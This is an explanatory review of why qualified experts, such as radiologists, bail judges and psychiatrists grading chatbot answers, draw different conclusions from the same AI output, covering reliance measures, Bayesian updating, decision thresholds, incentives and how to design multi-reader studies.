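# How experts reach different conclusions from the same AI output, and how to measure and handle it

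## What it means for experts to disagree about the same model output

Many professionals now see a computer model's prediction, score or written answer when making decisions. Two equally qualified people can draw different conclusions from the same output. Researchers have studied this mostly in radiology, in bail hearings and among clinicians who grade chatbot answers.

In an invented example, an image-reading program gives a 0.35 probability that a coughing patient's chest X-ray shows an airspace opacity, a cloudy patch where the lung should hold air. Two radiologists look at the same X-ray and the same probability, and one orders a CT scan while the other does not. Both have read the number correctly, but whether the patient gets the scan depends on which radiologist is on shift.

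*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. In some conditions they also saw the patient's clinical history, probabilities from CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest films, or both. For each possible disease, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present, then gave a yes-or-no recommendation on treatment or follow-up. Having both answers is useful because experts can disagree on either one. Two radiologists may both give a probability of 0.3 but disagree about follow-up because one thinks a missed disease is far worse than an unnecessary test. Or they may weigh those errors alike but give different probabilities because they started from different priors. Experts also revise their beliefs more readily than their recommendations. In *The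 Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a 2024 simulation with CT scans of lung nodules, radiologists who had just seen the AI results revised their estimate of malignancy in 32 of 140 assessments, but their follow-up advice in only 12.

### The basic terms

*Model output* is anything the system shows a person, such as a class, a probability, a risk category, a recommendation, an explanation or a written answer. An *expert* is someone whose training or official position entitles them to make the decision without the model, such as a radiologist, a psychiatrist or a judge. *Inter-expert disagreement* here means that experts reach different conclusions about the same case after seeing the same output.

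That last condition is easy to meet in an experiment but hard to check in a working hospital. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in one hospital system, before and after it adopted a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. When the program detects a clot, it puts an orange alert on the screen, with a heat map over the suspicious region. For the typical radiologist, nearly all the alerts arrived after the scan was open, and the median radiologist moved the cursor over the flagged image in only 32% of notifications. A radiologist can notice an alert without hovering over it, so the other 68% may still have been seen. Hospital logs can show that an output was available to the reader, but not whether the reader took it in.

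An *override* is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation. Overrides of the embolism program are simple to count because its output is either "detected" or "not detected". On average, radiologists declined to diagnose a clot in 15.9% of the scans it flagged and diagnosed one in 2.8% of the scans it did not flag. The invented 0.35 is a probability, not a recommendation, so neither radiologist in the example has overridden anything unless the hospital has a rule such as "scan everyone above 0.3". An override is also not necessarily a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang start from this uncertainty in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions. A judge who departs from the algorithm may be adding private information (facts about the case that the model lacks) or may be bringing back the human errors that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

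*Reliance* is how far a person's decision moves towards the model output, and researchers measure it in several ways. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the model's. The weight of advice suits answers on a continuous scale:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (model output − first answer)

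A radiologist who began at 0.20, saw an output of 0.60 and ended at 0.30 (invented figures again) has a weight of advice of 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. For choices between discrete recommendations, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H], the probability that the decision-maker's action a matches the AI recommendation y^AI, given that the human recommendation y^H was different. The condition is needed because nobody can tell which recommendation the person followed when the two are the same.

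All of these measures require knowing how the person would have judged the case without the model, and hospital and court records seldom include this. A radiologist who confirms 95% of flagged clots may be deferring to the program or may have seen the clots independently, and the override rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

Measures of reliance also don't show whether a person was right to change their answer. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for this, but they haven't agreed on its definition. For example, a person might start with a wrong answer, receive correct advice and finish with the right answer. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, one school of thought calls this appropriate reliance, another calls it correct AI reliance and a third calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Readers should check which definition each paper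 uses before comparing their numbers.

The *reference standard* is the answer against which researchers score the decisions. It may be an outcome, a test result or the opinion of other experts. Agarwal and colleagues had five board-certified chest radiologists read every case, and counted a disease as present if the average of their five probabilities exceeded 0.5. The result can differ from a majority vote. With invented probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.58, so the disease counts as present although three of the five thought it more likely absent. Agarwal and colleagues call the result a "diagnostic standard" rather than the truth. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where a test exists, which patients get it depends on what a radiologist recommended. They also tried other ways of building the standard. The alternatives that gave a yes-or-no answer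 matched the original in at least 88.9% of cases, and the main results held. Still, when the standard is itself an opinion, an expert who disagrees with it may be wrong, or may agree with a minority of the panel. In bail research, the outcome is missing for detained defendants because nobody observes what they would have done if released.

### Output as advice, and output as the thing judged

In every case so far, the output is *advice on a decision* about a patient or a defendant. The expert weighs it with other information and may have knowledge that the model lacks. Override and reliance make sense here because the expert can depart from the advice or move towards it.

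In a second body of evidence, experts grade the output itself, such as a chatbot's answer, and the grade is their conclusion. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, a physician reads a conversation, the model's response and one criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such marks by 186 physicians and found that the graders split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders, so a split usually means that one physician disagreed with one other, and a third grader might well have produced more splits.

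In a starker example, from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on five-point scales. They had first spent 90 minutes practising on examples and discussing their discrepancies. One scale, for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, measured how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. On that scale, one psychiatrist gave 170 of the responses a 4, and another gave 163 of those 170 a 2. The gap is so regular that carelessness seems an unlikely explanation.

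No patient outcome could show which psychiatrist was right, because the responses answered prompts that the researchers had written. In this kind of work, the experts' grades are usually the reference standard. Jafari and colleagues point out that developers use human judgments like these to train reward models (which score a chatbot's answers during its training), build filters for unsafe content and set benchmark scores.

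Whether an expert is taking advice from an output or judging it depends on what the expert has to decide, not on the output's form. For example, a doctor who changes a prescription after reading a chatbot's paragraph about a drug interaction is taking advice, while the same doctor scoring that paragraph for a developer is judging it.

### Matters that go by similar names

Experts disagree even without AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite concordance of 75.3% among pathologists reading breast biopsies, falling to 48% for borderline abnormal cells. Measuring how a model output affects disagreement therefore requires knowing how much the experts disagreed before they saw it. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, published in March 2026, reports agreement among five clinicians with and without AI assistance. Their agreement coefficient, on a scale where 0 is chance and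 1 is perfect, was 0.49 unaided and 0.61 with AI. Agreement rose with AI assistance, but considerable disagreement remained. Five readers is a very small sample, and more agreement is not necessarily better, since readers can converge on a model's mistakes. In this study, though, the three junior readers also became more accurate.

Experts can also disagree with the model without disagreeing with each other, as when two radiologists both reject the same flag. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024), a theoretical paper, traces disagreement between a person and an AI to two sources. They may use different features of the case (an attention difference) or give the same features different weights (a comprehension difference).

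Finally, different methods for explaining a model can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. LIME and SHAP, for example, each list the input features that contributed most to a prediction, and their lists may differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into this. One described a loan denial where the first explanation had a bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and the second had it counting against. Krishna and colleagues measure the conflict with quantities such as feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five with three shared features score 0.6. This can be calculated without an expert reading either list. In the machine-learning literature, "disagreement problem" usually means this conflict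 between methods, so a search for work on experts who disagree about the same explanation will return many papers on conflicting methods instead.

### What a team's average hides, and who bears the cost

Hospitals and vendors tend to report the average accuracy of a group of readers with and without the model, but this figure can stay the same while the amount of disagreement changes. Suppose two radiologists answer a yes-or-no question about 100 films, and each matches the reference standard on 80. They disagree only where one is right and the other is wrong, so they never disagree if they err on the same 20 films, but they disagree on 40 if their errors don't overlap.

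Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) examined 140 radiologists individually in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. With AI assistance, one radiologist's average error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by 1.44 points and another's rose by 1.30. Some of this spread is chance, because each person read only 60 patients' cases, but a mean near zero would not show the spread. Gains and losses can also cancel across cases. In the larger experiment that included these radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues found almost no average benefit from the AI's probabilities, because they helped on cases where the model was confident that disease was absent and did harm where it was uncertain.

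Each patient or defendant depends on one particular reader rather than the average one, and the stakes can be high. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 30% of people with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, against fewer than 10% of those who receive treatment. In the hospital system they studied, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the program flagged, while others accepted nearly all. These extremes call for some caution, because a few odd cases can produce a very high or very low rate for a radiologist who has read few scans. The quarter of radiologists with the lightest workload had read a median of seven scans each, and the program flags about one scan in ten.

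When judges respond differently to the same bail recommendation, defendants bear the consequences. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who often follow a risk tool's advice to release with judges who seldom do. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet recidivism was no different between the defendants assigned to the two groups. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, found differences between boroughs. Among people charged with a nonviolent felony whom the tool recommended for release without bail, those in the Bronx were 1.8 times more likely to be released that way than those in Manhattan or Staten Island.

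These field figures compare readers and judges who handled different cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of each gap. A Bronx defendant and a Staten Island defendant with the same recommendation can differ in ways that a judge sees but that are missing from the tool's data. Experiments that give everyone the same case rule out this explanation, but their decisions don't affect a real patient or defendant. Both kinds of study are needed because they have different weaknesses.

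### The work this leaves for a practitioner

When experts at a hospital, court service or AI developer disagree about the same output, the organisation first needs to find out why. The experts may have started with different beliefs, weigh false positives and false negatives differently, or know different things about the case. Measuring the disagreement requires a study in which several experts judge the same cases, and a suitable agreement coefficient. The organisation can then estimate which experts the output helps and which it harms, and test whether decisions improve when experts override it. Written answers need their own grading procedure, and experts may also interpret an explanation differently. Where experts have different strengths, it may help to train a system that decides which cases to pass on and to whom, a technique known as learning to defer, and to choose what the receiving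 expert sees. Experts will still disagree on some cases, and someone has to decide how to settle them.

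## Why the same output leads experts to different conclusions

Two formulas help distinguish the reasons experts disagree about the same output. The first describes how a belief should change, and the second describes when it is strong enough to act on.

Bayes' rule for changing a belief is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

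posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this output if the condition is present, divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. If a hypothetical program flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 20% of those who don't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4. A doctor with a prior of 10% goes from odds of 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%. A doctor with a prior of 30% goes from 3/7 to 12/7, or 63%. A third doctor, who starts at 10% but thinks the likelihood ratio is only 2, ends at 18%.

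The doctors who started at 10% and 30% gave the flag the same weight, yet the gap between them grew from 20 percentage points to 32. Sharing an output doesn't necessarily bring experts' estimates closer together, even when they all use it correctly.

The rule for acting depends on the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, and the cost of a miss, C_FN. If the probability of disease is p, treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not treating has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating is therefore the better choice when:

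p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A doctor who considers a miss three times as bad as a false alarm will treat a patient whose chance of disease is above 25%. A doctor who considers them equally bad will treat only above 50%. If both believe a patient has a 31% chance of disease, the first doctor treats and the second doesn't.

Experts can differ at any point in these calculations, and each cause of disagreement leaves a different trace.

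| Cause | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Different priors | Experts with the same case file give different probabilities before they see the output |
| Different private information | The gap shrinks when each expert learns the facts that the other had |
| Different beliefs about the model's reliability | Experts with the same prior move by different amounts, and those who rate the model as more accurate move further |
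| Counting evidence twice | An expert moves as far for a model that used the same cues as for an equally accurate test that used new ones |
| Different readings of a number or label | Experts translate the same output into different percentages |
| Different thresholds | Experts state the same probability but choose different actions |
| Different incentives | Decisions change when the rules or the likely blame change, although the information about the case does not |

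### Priors and private information

Experts can have different priors for good reasons. A doctor from a clinic where one patient in three has the disease will start with a higher estimate of its probability than a doctor from a clinic where it is rare. Private information is easier to share than a prior. If a judge knows that a defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court, the judge can tell a colleague, who can take it into account.

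Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues (2016), in *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania*, gave 200 judges, lawyers, probation officers and other court staff one-page summaries of six real cases. Participants estimated each offender's chance of arrest within three years, then saw the offender's risk score and the arrest rate for people with that score, and estimated again. Participants left 55% of their estimates unchanged, and 13% of participants changed none. The largest average shift was in a drug case, where the estimate fell from 64% to 50%, still well above the 26% arrest rate for people with that offender's score.

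Ruback and colleagues suggest that some participants saw the case as an exception. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this the "broken leg" problem. A formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Here, though, all the participants had read the same page, so none of them knew anything about the offender that the others didn't. An expert who does have private information should be able to say what it is, which is a good reason to ask for it when recording an override.

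### Trust in the model, and evidence counted twice

The sceptical doctor ended at 18% instead of 31% because of a lower opinion of the program. Such opinions do vary among professionals. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* surveyed judges, prosecutors, defenders and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions and found that their views on the value of risk tools were consistent in some ways and varied in others. But a survey of attitudes can't show how much these differences affect decisions.

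Even experts who agree about a model's accuracy can disagree about how much it adds to what they already know. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a doctor sees a shadow on the film that is four times as common in patients with the disease. The doctor's estimate rises to 31%. The program then flags the film because of the same shadow. The flag adds nothing, so the estimate should stay at 31%, but a doctor who treats it as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again and reaches 64%. (These numbers are also invented.)

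The correct likelihood ratio here compares patients with and without the disease only among those whose films show this shadow, so a program's overall accuracy rates don't provide it. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists' answers fitted a model in which people ignore this overlap and give the AI too little weight.

A model can help an expert who has the same facts, because it may combine them better. In the Pennsylvania study, the summaries contained the information behind the score, such as the offender's age and prior record. Participants' initial estimates in the drug case were still far above the arrest rate, so the score could help them weigh those facts.

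### How people update after an AI recommendation

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested whether people follow Bayes' rule when they don't know the data-generating process (DGP) behind an AI's advice. The 377 participants were US adults, not experts. Each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw advice from an "AI Assistant", either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

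The AI was right 76% of the time. Based on its record on these photographs, the "over" message has a likelihood ratio of 2.75 and the "under" message has a ratio of 4. These ratios allow a comparison between what people did and what they would have done by following Bayes' rule, if the AI's errors were independent of their own.

People moved most when the AI contradicted a belief they had seemed sure of. Participants who gave at most a 10% chance that the person was over 21 started at 2.5% on average and rose to 32% after an "over" message, whereas Bayes' rule would take someone from 2.5% to only about 7%. Participants with priors between 40% and 50% moved by only about 8 points after the same message, although Bayes' rule would take someone from 45% to 69%. Perhaps people who put the slider near zero were less certain than their answers implied, and reconsidered when the AI disagreed.

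A simpler rule fits these averages better. People whose belief already agrees with the message leave it alone, and people whose belief contradicts it move part of the way towards 50%:

new belief = 0.44 × old belief + 0.56 × 0.5

This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the data, compared with 42% for a flexible version of Bayes' rule. The two rules also have different implications for disagreement. If two people start at 10% and 60% and both see "over 21", this rule brings them closer together, to 32% and 60%, while Bayes' rule moves them further apart, to 23% and 80%.

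Participants also differed in how they updated. Kovach and colleagues estimate that about a third were closer to the Bayesian model and the rest to a more flexible version of the simple rule. About one in twelve never changed an answer. Participants gave the AI's message about 3 percentage points more weight for every 10 points more accurate they believed the AI to be. Those who were more confident in their own first answers gave it less weight. But telling half the participants the AI's actual accuracy rates made little difference to how they updated.

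The participants were untrained people judging faces for small bonuses, so the exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to doctors or judges. Kovach and colleagues re-analysed the data from Agarwal's radiologists and found suggestive evidence of a similar pattern in cases where the AI gave a high or low probability.

### What a number or label means to its reader

Experts can also reach different conclusions because they understand the output differently, which is likely when it is a label such as "high risk". *Improving Our Risk Communication* reports that practitioners overwhelmingly prefer such categories, although there is little agreement on what they mean.

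McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, measured how much people's interpretations of the same risk label vary. They surveyed 309 people who work in US juvenile justice, 79% of them probation officers and 15% judges or magistrates. Participants read about a 15-year-old who had been arrested for the first time and given a risk label, then estimated his chance of committing another crime within a year. Estimates ranged from 0% to 50% for the "low" label and from 0% to 90% for the "high" label.

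Some of that range may come from different views of the boy's story. But participants also gave percentages for an unspecified youth with each label, where there was no story to interpret. For "high", the average was 61% with a standard deviation of 19 points, so answers of 42% and 80% were both ordinary. Occupation explained a little of the variation, with judges averaging 56% for "high" and probation staff 61%. When a probation officer writes a report for a judge, the same word can therefore mean a higher risk to the officer than to the judge.

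The percentage each participant gave predicted whether they would send the boy to a residential facility, but it explained only a small part of the variation. The label alone did not predict this decision. Some participants also misunderstood their local tools. McPhee and colleagues found that 18 of the 33 who said their tool reports a percentage chance of reoffending worked in states whose tools have no such figures.

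People also interpret the same probability words differently in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average and "very likely" to mean 84%, but interpretations varied widely within and between studies.

A label can also conceal risk. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) warns against medical AI that reports only the most likely category. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program gives a 60% chance that a breast lesion belongs in a category where 1% of lesions are cancer, and a 40% chance that it belongs in one where 30% are. The most likely category suggests a cancer risk of 1%, but the overall risk is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30%, or 12.6%. A doctor who considers only the label and one who asks about the alternatives could reasonably want different follow-up.

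Replacing labels with numbers removes only some of this ambiguity, because a model's probability already depends on how common the condition is assumed to be. In the chest X-ray example, if the model's probability is based on a prevalence of 10%, an output of 0.35 is fairly strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4.8. If it is based on a prevalence of 25%, the ratio is only 1.6. Two radiologists who guess different prevalences will therefore take different amounts of evidence from the same number.

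How a number is presented seems to matter less, at least on average. *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias* gave vignettes to 246 people who work in pretrial courts, and found that release recommendations did not depend on whether the risk was given as a probability or a frequency, or whether it was framed as a chance of success or failure. Ashley Rodriguez compared a single probability with a range among 298 judges, pretrial officers and lawyers, and found no effect on how they appraised risk. In Pennsylvania, the choice between a table and a graph made a small difference for burglaries and none for thefts or drug crimes. But these studies compare group averages, and a format could make readers agree more or less without changing the average. The studies therefore don't settle whether better presentation would reduce disagreement.

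### Different thresholds

Thresholds vary with the disease and the treatment as well as with the doctor. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Because delay can kill, doctors may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. Real decisions often involve two thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains a model that Pauker and colleagues described in 1980, in which a doctor does nothing below the test threshold, orders a test between the two thresholds, and treats without further tests above the treatment threshold. The radiologists in the earlier example may have disagreed about a CT scan because their test thresholds were on either side of 35%.

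New evidence should change a doctor's estimate of the probability of disease, but not the thresholds for testing or treating. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* found that clinicians' thresholds changed little after they saw the result of a patient's home flu test. The test threshold went from 24% to 26%, and the treatment threshold from 63% to 59%. These figures describe the clinicians as a group, so individuals could still have differed widely.

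*The threshold model revisited* argues that doctors probably act on different thresholds, and that this partly explains the great variation in medical practice. It also points out that doctors often act above or below the threshold that expected-utility theory prescribes. Asking doctors how bad they consider each error may therefore predict their decisions poorly. A more reliable method is to record the probability and the decision over many cases and see at what probability each doctor starts to act.

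### Incentives, and what a recommendation adds to a score

The costs in the threshold formula are those the decision-maker sees, including any blame for a mistake. A recommendation can change who gets that blame.

Kentucky provides a good test because judges there had risk ratings before they had recommendations. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies about 131,000 bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. A pretrial officer phoned a judge to describe the case, and could mention whether a points-based tool rated the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The tool still calculated the ratings the same way. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, the new recommendation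 should not have affected a judge who already knew the rating.

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. Some of this rise might have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the ratings; this had previously been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. For defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, the recommendation itself still raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40%, since judges had been lenient in only about 16% of cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a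 "low" rating.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake less damaging to judges. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the law recommended release. In an invented example, a judge who considers a bad release three times as bad as unnecessary money bail sets money bail when the risk is above 25%. If the recommendation makes a bad release only twice as bad for the judge, that threshold rises to 33%. A judge who estimates the defendant's risk at 30% would then switch from money bail to release, even though the estimate hasn't changed.

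The data fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure the costs directly. Judges may also have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or to avoid giving a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough of a reason. These explanations also involve a change in judges' incentives rather than in their beliefs about the defendant.

Albright's results are averages across judges, so they don't show whether some judges responded more than others. Some probably did, since judges work under different pressures. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The judges faced heavy caseloads, conflicting legal duties and public scrutiny. A judge who worries about press coverage may cite a high score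 that a colleague would ignore.

### The same risk information for a richer and a poorer defendant

Risk information can also change which facts about a case matter to a judge. In a 2020 experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, summarised in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, 340 judges each sentenced one fictional drug offender. The offender was either relatively poor or relatively affluent, and only some files included risk assessment information.

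| Probability of incarceration | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same information made incarceration about 15 percentage points more likely for the poorer defendant and 15 points less likely for the more affluent one. The average rate for the two defendants stayed at about 53%, so a study that looked only at the overall rate would have found no effect. Skeem and colleagues think that judges treated poverty as a hardship that made the offender less blameworthy until the file drew attention to risk, and then treated it as a sign that he would reoffend.

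This reversal shows variation between cases. Each judge saw only one version, so the experiment can't show whether some judges reacted to the risk information more strongly than others, or whether two particular judges would have disagreed about both defendants. The researchers also chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was reasonable, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in real courtrooms.

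### When Bayesian reasoners may rationally differ

Two people with the same prior and the same evidence, who agree on how likely that evidence is under each possibility, will reach the same probability unless one of them makes a mistake. People with the same evidence can therefore still disagree if they have different priors or different beliefs about the process that produced the evidence.

Bayes' rule doesn't determine which prior to start from. Strong evidence eventually outweighs most differences in priors, but a single output is rarely that strong. The doctor who started at 10% would need a likelihood ratio of 171 to reach 95%, and the flag in the example had a ratio of 4.

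Beliefs about the model leave even more room for disagreement. Kovach and colleagues point out that if a person may hold any view about how an AI produces its recommendations, Bayes' rule can justify a move from any probability between 0 and 1 to any other. Only a prior of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. An expert who becomes *less* worried after the program raises an alarm could be rational, for example if they believe that it tends to raise false alarms on this kind of film. To show that an expert has updated badly, a researcher therefore needs to know what the expert believed about the model, as well as the expert's probabilities before and after seeing its output.

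Talking to each other should remove some of these differences. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians have the same prior, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This is because a colleague's estimate is evidence about what the colleague knows. A doctor at 31% who learns that an equally competent colleague is at 63% should wonder what the colleague has seen. If they still disagree after comparing notes, they may have different priors or different views of the model, or one of them may have reasoned badly.

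## Designing a study and measuring agreement

To find out which of these causes is responsible, researchers need several experts to judge the same cases with and without the model output. In medicine, this is called a multi-reader multi-case study. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for validating new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*. The results depend on how researchers assign the cases, when they show the output and what they count as a correct answer.

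### Which experts read which cases

In a fully crossed study, every expert reads every case. The researcher can compare any two experts on the full set and tell a strict expert from one who happened to get difficult cases. The drawback is the workload. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists in Singapore to each read 500 mammograms twice, for a total of 17,000 readings.

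Dividing the cases among the experts reduces each expert's work but can make it impossible to measure agreement. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* divided 480 prostate scans among 16 readers, 30 each, so only one reader saw each scan. The study could test whether the software improved accuracy but not whether two readers agreed. Hospital and court records also usually have only one expert's judgment per case, so researchers who use them to compare experts have to rely on cases being assigned almost at random.

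A compromise is to give each case to a few experts. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), 32 readers made 800 assessments of 192 people, so about four readers assessed each person. Each assessment included an unaided and an AI-assisted answer. Answers from the same reader tend to resemble each other, as do answers about the same patient, and the analysis has to allow for both. The researchers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data at random, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. They resampled the readers as well as the patients. Resampling only the patients would not have shown how much the result depended on the particular 32 readers.

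### Reading a case with and without the output

An expert can read the same cases with and without the AI output, or different cases in each condition. Using the same cases removes differences in difficulty from the comparison, so the study needs fewer cases. But experts may remember a case and repeat their earlier answer, so researchers usually leave a washout period between the two readings.

There is no ideal length for this washout period. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found washouts ranging from a few hours to two months, and cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. People can remember difficult cases for much longer than that, which favours a long gap. But a reader's criteria may change over a long gap, and that change could look like an effect of the AI.

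The order of the readings also affects the result. In the Singapore study, all the radiologists read without AI first and with AI a month later, so any benefit from practice counts as a benefit of the AI. A crossover design deals with this by having half the readers start with the AI. Suppose the AI adds 4 points to accuracy and practice adds 2. Readers who start unaided do 6 points better with the AI, and readers who start with the AI do only 2 points better with it. The average is 4, which is the true effect of the AI. The design fails if what readers learn from the AI in the first session helps them when they work alone in the second.

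Giving each expert different cases with and without the AI prevents them from remembering a case from the other condition, but chance may put harder cases in one condition, so the study needs more cases. This design also leaves fewer readings to compare. If each expert reads every case once, with the AI on a random half chosen separately for each expert, two experts will both have the AI on only about a quarter of the cases and both work without it on another quarter.

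Any study design needs some cases where the AI is wrong, so that researchers can tell whether experts repeat its mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included ten cases in which the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The nine readers in the study did not know how the researchers had chosen the cases.

### Showing the output before or after a first answer

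Researchers can show experts the AI output together with the case, or ask them for a provisional answer before showing the output. A provisional answer provides the baseline needed to measure reliance, but giving one may change how the expert uses the output.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested how the timing of AI output affects experts' answers. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each dog had. An AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those with a score of at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags along with the X-ray. The other eight saw them only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

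Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. Both groups would have reported some of these findings without the AI, so a better comparison is between findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off for flagging. The AI scored these as about equally likely but flagged only those above the cut-off. Radiologists who saw the AI's findings from the start reported 48% of findings scored between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those scored between 55% and 59%. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%, respectively.

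The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although they changed about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the flags. Asking for a provisional answer gives the researcher a baseline, but it may understate how much the output would influence experts who see it immediately. The two groups contained different people, so individual habits may explain some of the difference between them. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it compares two ways of using the AI but doesn't measure the effect of having it.

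In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both orders with the same eight radiologists. In the first stage, each radiologist read 75 prostate MRI scans, giving a diagnosis for each scan before seeing the AI's prediction and a final answer afterward. At least 30 days later, they saw a summary of their own accuracy and the AI's, then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first stage, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

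In the first stage, the radiologists' initial diagnoses conflicted with the AI's in 181 of 600 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 37 of these and were right in 29. They kept their own answer in the other 144 and were right in only 64. Their final answers differed from the AI's in 24.5% of readings in the first stage and 21.6% in the second.

This small shift towards the AI fits the veterinary result, but Chen and colleagues changed both the timing of the prediction and the feedback on accuracy between the stages. A group that saw the prediction first without feedback would have helped to separate their effects. The AI was also more accurate on the second set of scans, at 76% compared with 69% on the first. On the 50 scans that appeared in both stages, the radiologists were 62.5% accurate without the AI, 65.7% when they saw its prediction after answering and 64.7% when they saw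 it first. The AI alone was 70% accurate.

A hospital that wants to know how its staff will perform with a program should test the order it plans to use. It can still get a baseline from a separate unaided session.

### Repeat readings

Experts also disagree with themselves. Researchers can measure this by showing them some cases again under the same conditions, preferably without telling them. *QICOM* (2026) describes a proposed protocol with eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats. In *Interreader and Intrareader Reproducibility of 18F-Flotufolastat Image Interpretation*, a study of prostate cancer scans, each reader reread a random 20% of the images at least four weeks after the first reading.

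A simple model of a score shows why these repeats are useful:

score = mean + expert + case + expert×case + occasion

The mean is the average over all experts and cases. The expert term is how far one expert's scores tend to be above or below that average, and its variation between experts is *level noise*. The case term is how high the case scores on average, which is what the scores are meant to capture. The expert×case term is one expert's lasting reaction to a particular case, and its variation is *pattern noise*. For example, a generally lenient radiologist may be strict about small nodules. The occasion term covers everything that would change if the same expert read the same case again, such as tiredness or a momentary lapse, and its variation is *occasion noise*.

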